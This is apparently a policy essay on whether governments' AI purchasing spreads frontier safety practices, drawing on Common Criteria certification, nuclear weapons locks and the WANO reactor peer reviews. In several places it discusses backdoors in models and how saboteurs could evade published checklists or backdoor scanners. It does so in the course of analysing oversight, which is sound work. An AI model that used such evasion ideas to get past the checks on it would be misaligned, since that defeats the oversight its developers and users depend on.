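Governments have sometimes used their buying power to loosen developers' restrictions. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed this between 2024 and 2026. By then all four were seeking defence work, as were xAI and Mistral. Anthropic kept two restrictions, and the Pentagon excluded it. People disagree about whether limits on military use make anyone safer, but the change shows that developers will revise their policies for a large government customer. They would probably do the same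 for a customer that wanted more testing.

Commercial rivalry has also weakened some pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous levels, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A government could pay its own supplier to keep such a pledge, for example by guaranteeing the supplier's income during a delay.

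Chatham House advises middle powers that pool their efforts to agree on common purchasing standards so that they can bargain with suppliers together. It does not specifically propose frontier safety terms, but they would suit this approach. If ten governments asked for the same tests, a foreign developer could run them once and sell to all ten. If each government bought only from its own supplier, they could still require the same tests, but they would have no joint purchase to offer or withhold. Chatham House also warns that countries that align with a superpower may have to adopt its standards even when these conflict with their own preferences. This could spread good practices or bad ones.

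### Government institutes that test together

Practices also spread through the officials who test models. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to work together on a network to advance the science of AI safety, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024). The network started work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", a word the American institute had already dropped from its own name and the British institute had replaced with "security".

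The network's joint tests have mostly focused on testing methods. In one exercise, members tested two open-weight models, one from Mistral and one from Google, in ten languages. They found that safeguards tended to be a little weaker in other languages than in English, and that people still needed to check the automated scoring. A later exercise covered AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how to measure the agents' hacking skills.

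This work depends very little on who buys which model. Kenya, a member of the network, has no frontier developer, but its specialists can learn by testing models that anyone can download. Specialists in a country with its own developer can also practise on models still in training, but that helps the network only if the government's specialists can get into the developer's offices and share some of what they learn with colleagues abroad. A supplier that does secret work for the state may let them in but not let them share what they learn.

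Neither China nor the United Arab Emirates was among the network's founding members. The network can therefore spread methods among the US and its partners more easily than between the US and China, the two countries that matter most. Some companies have a similar arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what. FLI found no sign that Mistral took part in any such arrangement.

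### How news of broken cryptography travelled

A discovery announced on 5 December 2026 shows how safety information can follow national ties. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when they found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

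The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the discovery, and that the agency confirmed it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. Other governments may have had private briefings too, but any that didn't would have had to plan their response without knowing which of their systems were at risk.

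The companies had good reason to be careful, since publishing the methods could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also favours careful disclosure, but she warns against assuming that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a foreign ministry left out of the early briefings has less time to prepare than its officials think.

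Purchasing does not explain why the US government heard first. Anthropic informed it even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and stopped buying from it. OpenAI had told FLI earlier in the year that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Both companies are based in the US, whose government can restrict their models and has the experts to check a finding like this one. A foreign government that bought more American AI would probably not have heard any earlier.

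A country with its own developer might be the first to hear of that developer's discoveries, and could trade them for other countries' findings. But a developer that trails the leading companies will usually make such discoveries after they do. Most governments would gain more from an agreement on early warnings with the US or the leading companies. Such an agreement could cover any customer whose systems were at risk, whether or not the customer's government had a national supplier.

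### Why adoption doesn't show that purchasing caused it

Some national suppliers favoured by their governments have adopted frontier safety practices, but this doesn't show that the governments caused them to do so. Simmons and colleagues warn against a similar mistake in studying how policies spread, because countries may adopt the same policy in response to the same problem without influencing one another. In his review *Transnational diffusion*, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi likewise reserves the word "diffusion" for changes that result from interdependence.

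South Korea's national AI competition cannot have prompted Naver to publish its safety framework, because Naver published it in 2024 and the government did not announce the competition until June 2025. A more likely reason is that Naver had signed the Seoul commitments at a summit its own government co-hosted. Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, which was the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are large American companies that did not need the support of a national preference.

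Two of the signatories are from Abu Dhabi. TII, the state research institute behind the Falcon models, is the more obvious national supplier, but by December 2025 only G42, a technology group, had published a framework. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 under an agreement that included security and safety commitments backed by the US and UAE governments. Foreign partners may therefore have influenced G42 more than its own government's purchasing did. One pair of organisations can't prove this, and G42 may simply have had more staff to write policies.

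Safety practices can also lead to government contracts, because a government that wants a dependable supplier may choose one that already tests its models carefully. In addition, the best-funded developers are more likely both to win government business and to employ safety specialists.

The same caution applies to suppliers that have adopted few safety practices. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage might have published no framework even if South Korea had bought all its AI from abroad, because their models are below the legal thresholds and few customers ask for one. Mistral's record is harder to excuse because it broke its own promise, but European governments' support for the company does not show that they caused it to do so.

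Better evidence would follow the test that Simmons and colleagues set for coercion: identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted the practice, and show how the pressure reached those who adopted it. For purchasing, researchers would need a dated contract that requires a practice, a supplier that adopts the practice afterwards, and a similar supplier that has no such contract and does not adopt it. To show that the practice then spread abroad, they would also need to find foreign developers that adopted it because of the first supplier and not because of a new law.

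South Korea could provide such a test in early 2027, when its science ministry chooses the final two teams. If the ministry required the winners to publish a framework and accept outside testing, researchers could compare them with the eliminated teams. The comparison would be imperfect, because the winners will probably already be stronger companies. The test would work better if the ministry announced the requirement before choosing, because researchers could then also see what all three remaining companies did to qualify.

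## What security certification and nuclear safety show about sharing practice

South Korea may eventually show whether a purchasing condition can spread frontier safety practices, but there are already decades of experience from computer security and nuclear power. Governments wanted national control of both technologies, yet many shared safety methods with other countries, sometimes including rivals.

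### How a security product earns its certificate

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and encrypted drives. The vendor first writes a security target, which sets out what its product should do. Government agencies can also write a protection profile, which lists the security functions they want from a whole class of products. In the US, the vendor then hires an accredited commercial laboratory to check the product against the target. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA manages, reviews the laboratory's work and, if satisfied, issues a certificate.

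Evaluation has seven levels. Higher levels require more evidence about how the vendor designed and built the product, but only levels 4 and above require evaluators to see any source code.

Government purchasing created much of the demand for certificates. From July 2002, US agencies buying commercial security products for systems that handle classified information or intelligence had to choose evaluated ones. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reports that NIAP's list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. By contrast, Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, partly because British buyers and developers had shown little demand for them, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The two countries differed in other ways, but the timing of the American growth fits the purchasing rule well.

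The rule also seems to have changed how vendors worked. Six of the seven that GAO visited said evaluation had improved their development process, and one thought the improvements would carry over to its other products. GAO could not check the vendors' claims against data on flaws. Still, these accounts are closer to the evidence that supporters of the contract view need than anything yet available for AI.

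An agency could satisfy the rule with a certificate from any country in the recognition arrangement, so a foreign vendor could sell to American agencies by passing the same tests as a domestic one. NIAP (2023) still says its scheme covers products from American and international vendors. If the US had bought only American products, it would have given foreign vendors no reason to have theirs evaluated.

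### Accepting another country's tests

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, so vendors don't have to pay for a separate evaluation in each member country. By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 members and a shared list of 247 products. NIAP, the US scheme, had evaluated 127, so roughly half of the listed products had probably gone through another country's scheme.

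Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, so small countries can avoid the cost of running a full scheme. New Zealand stopped issuing certificates and left the work to Australia. Singapore withdrew in 2015 because it could not staff its programme properly, rejoined a year later and was issuing certificates by 2019. France, India and South Korea also issue certificates. All three now support national AI developers, so wanting a domestic industry has not stopped them from relying on foreign tests of security products.

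In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement, which had covered certificates up to level 4. They now accept only levels 1 and 2, unless the evaluators used a collaborative protection profile, in which case the limit is still level 4. Groups of governments, vendors and laboratories write these profiles, and each of the early groups had about ten countries and 10 to 20 vendors. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, a certificate at level 3 or above without such a profile counts abroad as level 2.

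The members wanted comparable, reproducible results. A foreign buyer gains little from a demanding evaluation if another laboratory might have reached a different conclusion about the same product. The members also wanted better security in ordinary products without higher prices or long delays. Dag Ströman, the Swedish official who chaired the management committee, also wanted to spare vendors from meeting "similar but disparate national requirements".

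Some evaluators thought the reform would make evaluation mechanical. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), published by the testing company atsec while members were discussing the changes, argued that nobody could write a profile so exact that evaluators need only follow it. It said that an evaluation that was merely a checklist had "no value at all". atsec sells skilled evaluation, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the objection is serious for sabotage because a saboteur can also read the checklist.

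### Countries that kept their own schemes

The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, but China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates were not among them. China has several certification schemes of its own. Information security products used by state agencies need a Chinese security mark, according to Milton in the *China Business Review*. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, notes that encryption products on an official list need certification before government agencies can buy them.

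Chinese certification can also work as a national preference, because the result may depend on the maker's nationality as well as the product. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* warns that reviewers may ask foreign companies for source code and other sensitive material, and that regulators may consider local companies more secure simply because they are local and seem easier to control. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, lists a stricter Chinese scheme, reported in 2007, that barred foreign products from the most sensitive government systems.

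The EU has also set up its own scheme, EUCC, which is based on the Common Criteria but is part of European law. It is open to foreign products. For example, the online database sec-certs lists Dutch EUCC certificates for network switches made by the American company Cisco. A bloc can therefore control the testing without requiring the product to be domestic.

### What the certificates caught

NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every product had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory found documentation errors in all 90 products it had evaluated. GAO does not mention anyone finding a deliberate backdoor.

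The method makes such a discovery unlikely, because evaluators check whether a product does what the vendor says it does, and a vendor would not list a hidden function in its security target. If evaluators find a flaw in a feature, the vendor can remove that feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. At levels 1 and 2, which members accept most freely, the evaluators may never see the code. The US committee that made the purchasing rule warned that being on the list did not make a product secure.

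A product can also conform to a standard that contains a backdoor. The American rule accepted products that had passed NIST's separate encryption tests. From 2006, NIST's approved methods included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator suspected of containing a backdoor, so a vendor that implemented it exactly as written would have passed.

NIAP had not collected figures on flaws and fixes because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors, so nobody could say how well the scheme worked overall. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products also complained that the listed products were not the latest versions. Vendors could ask NIAP to check only what had changed since the last evaluation, but a saboteur could tamper with an update before anyone checked it.

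### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are about as national and secret as a technology can be, yet the US has sometimes wanted its rivals to make theirs safer. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would do the same.

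The US was much less willing to share the locks later. It did not give them to China when Chinese specialists showed interest in the 1990s. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the US had spent almost $100 million after 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but had decided against sharing the locks. American officials worried that sharing them could break the law and reveal too much about how American weapons worked. Pakistani officials worried that the locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A country that accepts a safety device from a rival has to consider that the device could be a means of sabotage.

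The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains this pattern in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). A country can share a simple technique by explaining the principle. Kennedy's locks were basic enough that Soviet engineers could then build their own without seeing an American weapon. By the 1990s the locks were part of the weapon's internal design, so explaining how to build a good one meant discussing the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, summarises Ding's conclusion that sharing complex techniques requires close technical cooperation and much trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

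American work with Russia supports this. From 1994, the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together to protect nuclear material, and their scientists got to know one another over years of visits. A similar American exchange with Chinese laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American allegations of Chinese spying.

These are only a few cases, and they differed in more than complexity. In late 1962 the Cuban missile crisis had just given both superpowers an unusually strong reason to prevent accidents. Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made helping it legally awkward. Ding's distinction is still persuasive for the locks, because the US made the principle public during one of the worst periods of the Cold War and withheld the detailed technology from countries it was on better terms with.

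### Reactor operators after Chernobyl

Civil reactors were national projects too. The Soviet Union had its own designs, and operators in the East and West knew little about how the other side ran its plants. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 persuaded them that an accident anywhere would hurt all of them. On 15 May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, nearly all of the world's roughly 150 nuclear plant operators attended, representing 31 countries. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," said Lord Marshall, who chaired Britain's electricity generating board.

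WANO started with visits, and within two years staff from every nuclear plant in the former Soviet Union had been to a Western plant and Western staff had been to every Soviet one, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Many plants later formed lasting partnerships. In 1992 an international team carried out WANO's first peer review, at Paks in Hungary. In these reviews, people from other companies watch how a plant works and report privately to its operator. By the end of 2009, WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once.

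The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the clearest case of countries keeping their own technology while sharing safety practice with rivals. No operator had to buy a foreign reactor or give up its own. WANO has also survived bad political relations. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* quotes its outgoing chairman, Tom Mitchell, as saying the organisation stayed united through the war in Ukraine, including the military occupation of a nuclear plant. WANO still had its Moscow centre and was setting up another in Shanghai.

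WANO's effect on reactor safety is harder to measure, because counting visits and reviews doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. The best figures come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American body on which WANO was modelled. A typical American plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. INPO's chief executive credited self-regulation as one of several causes. But INPO has stronger powers than WANO. Its rating of each plant affects the plant's insurance premiums, and it works with a single national regulator. For many years WANO relied mostly on persuasion, although it could take its concerns to an operator's board.

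WANO's reviews were also limited to how staff ran a plant and did not cover its design or location. In 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said the industry had been overconfident and had not applied the lessons of earlier accidents to reactor design, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). WANO then extended its reviews to some design questions, made them more frequent and planned to nearly triple its staff.

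### Separating safety methods from secrets

Ding's distinction can apply to each AI safety practice separately. For most frontier practices, another country can copy one part from a public document, but the other part requires secrets or close cooperation.

| Practice | What others can copy easily | What is hard to share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The published policy | Evidence that the developer follows it |
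| Dangerous-capability tests | The format and the thresholds | Detailed questions about weapons |
| Protection of weights | General rules, such as limits on staff access | How one developer's defences work |
| Incident reporting | The form and the deadlines | Full accounts that would expose customers or unrepaired flaws |
| Backdoor detection | Published scanners | Unpublished tests that saboteurs could learn to evade |

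*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers three dangers in joint research: it could improve a rival's AI, leak sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. One of its examples is testing whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A good test of this kind covers the steps where amateurs usually fail, so a rival who saw the questions would learn which steps those are. Governments could agree on what to test and what result is too dangerous, and each could write its own questions.

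National purchasing makes little difference to the left side of the table, because anyone can read a published framework. It could matter more to the right side, because a developer that does classified work for its government has more secrets to protect.

### Agreeing on a common test

The Common Criteria worked across borders because members had agreed on what a certificate meant. AI has no equivalent certificate that governments accept from one another, although the joint exercises between AI institutes are a start. Experts can list and test each function of a firewall, but a general-purpose model can do so many things that no list would be complete.

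Developers replace their models quickly, so an AI certificate would be more useful if it covered their procedures as well as the version tested. For example, evaluators in Seoul and Paris could use much the same method to check who can change a model's weights. A government could then require the certificate of every supplier, including its own national one, and a small country could accept an ally's results instead of hiring a full team of evaluators. The certificate would make some kinds of sabotage harder, but the record of the Common Criteria gives no reason to think it would reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

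Some countries would also have more say over the tests than others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that arrangements run by a club of advanced states can deepen the divide between them and everyone else, a criticism also made of the nuclear regime. The Common Criteria reduced this problem slightly by inviting countries that issue no certificates to help write the profiles. That doesn't help countries outside the arrangement, and for frontier AI the most important of these would again be China.

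### Whether everyone suffers from a failure

Reactor operators cooperated because Chernobyl had damaged the whole industry. Some AI failures would also harm more than those responsible. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the virus would spread beyond the country that made the model, so even rival countries have a reason to want each other's developers to test whether their models could give such help.

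Unlike a biological disaster, a backdoor in one government's model harms that government and the people who depend on it, while a rival may gain from it or may even have planted it. So the US and China have good reason to exchange methods for preventing such a disaster but much less reason to help each other find backdoors. Allies that use the same open-weight models do share an interest in detecting backdoors.

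The risk of shared harm may also persuade organizations to share safety practices only after an accident. American operators set up INPO after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and an international version followed only after Chernobyl.

### Trusting the inspectors

WANO's reviewers get candid answers partly because their reports are confidential. José Gago, Mitchell's successor, describes the association as "based on the confidentiality and self-confidence of its members". Confidentiality helps operators learn from one another, but it gives an outside buyer little evidence about any particular plant. A government choosing an AI model needs results it can see. The Common Criteria publishes certificates but keeps much of the laboratories' findings private, so buyers get only part of that evidence. Britain's Huawei inspectors published serious criticism, but only under a special agreement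 with the company.

AI developers also have more to lose from a visit than most electricity companies do. A plant in Hungary rarely competes for customers with one in Spain, but AI developers sell to the same customers around the world, and a visiting engineer could learn a valuable training technique. Reviewers from government institutes or independent laboratories would pose less risk than a competitor's staff, provided they were not about to join a competitor themselves.

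A national supplier could let foreign reviewers see how it vets staff, controls access to its weights and responds to incidents, without showing them the version of its model it builds for its own government. This would resemble WANO's early reviews, which examined how people ran a nuclear plant but not the plant's design. It would also have the same weakness, because reviewers could approve everything they saw and still miss a flaw in the model itself.
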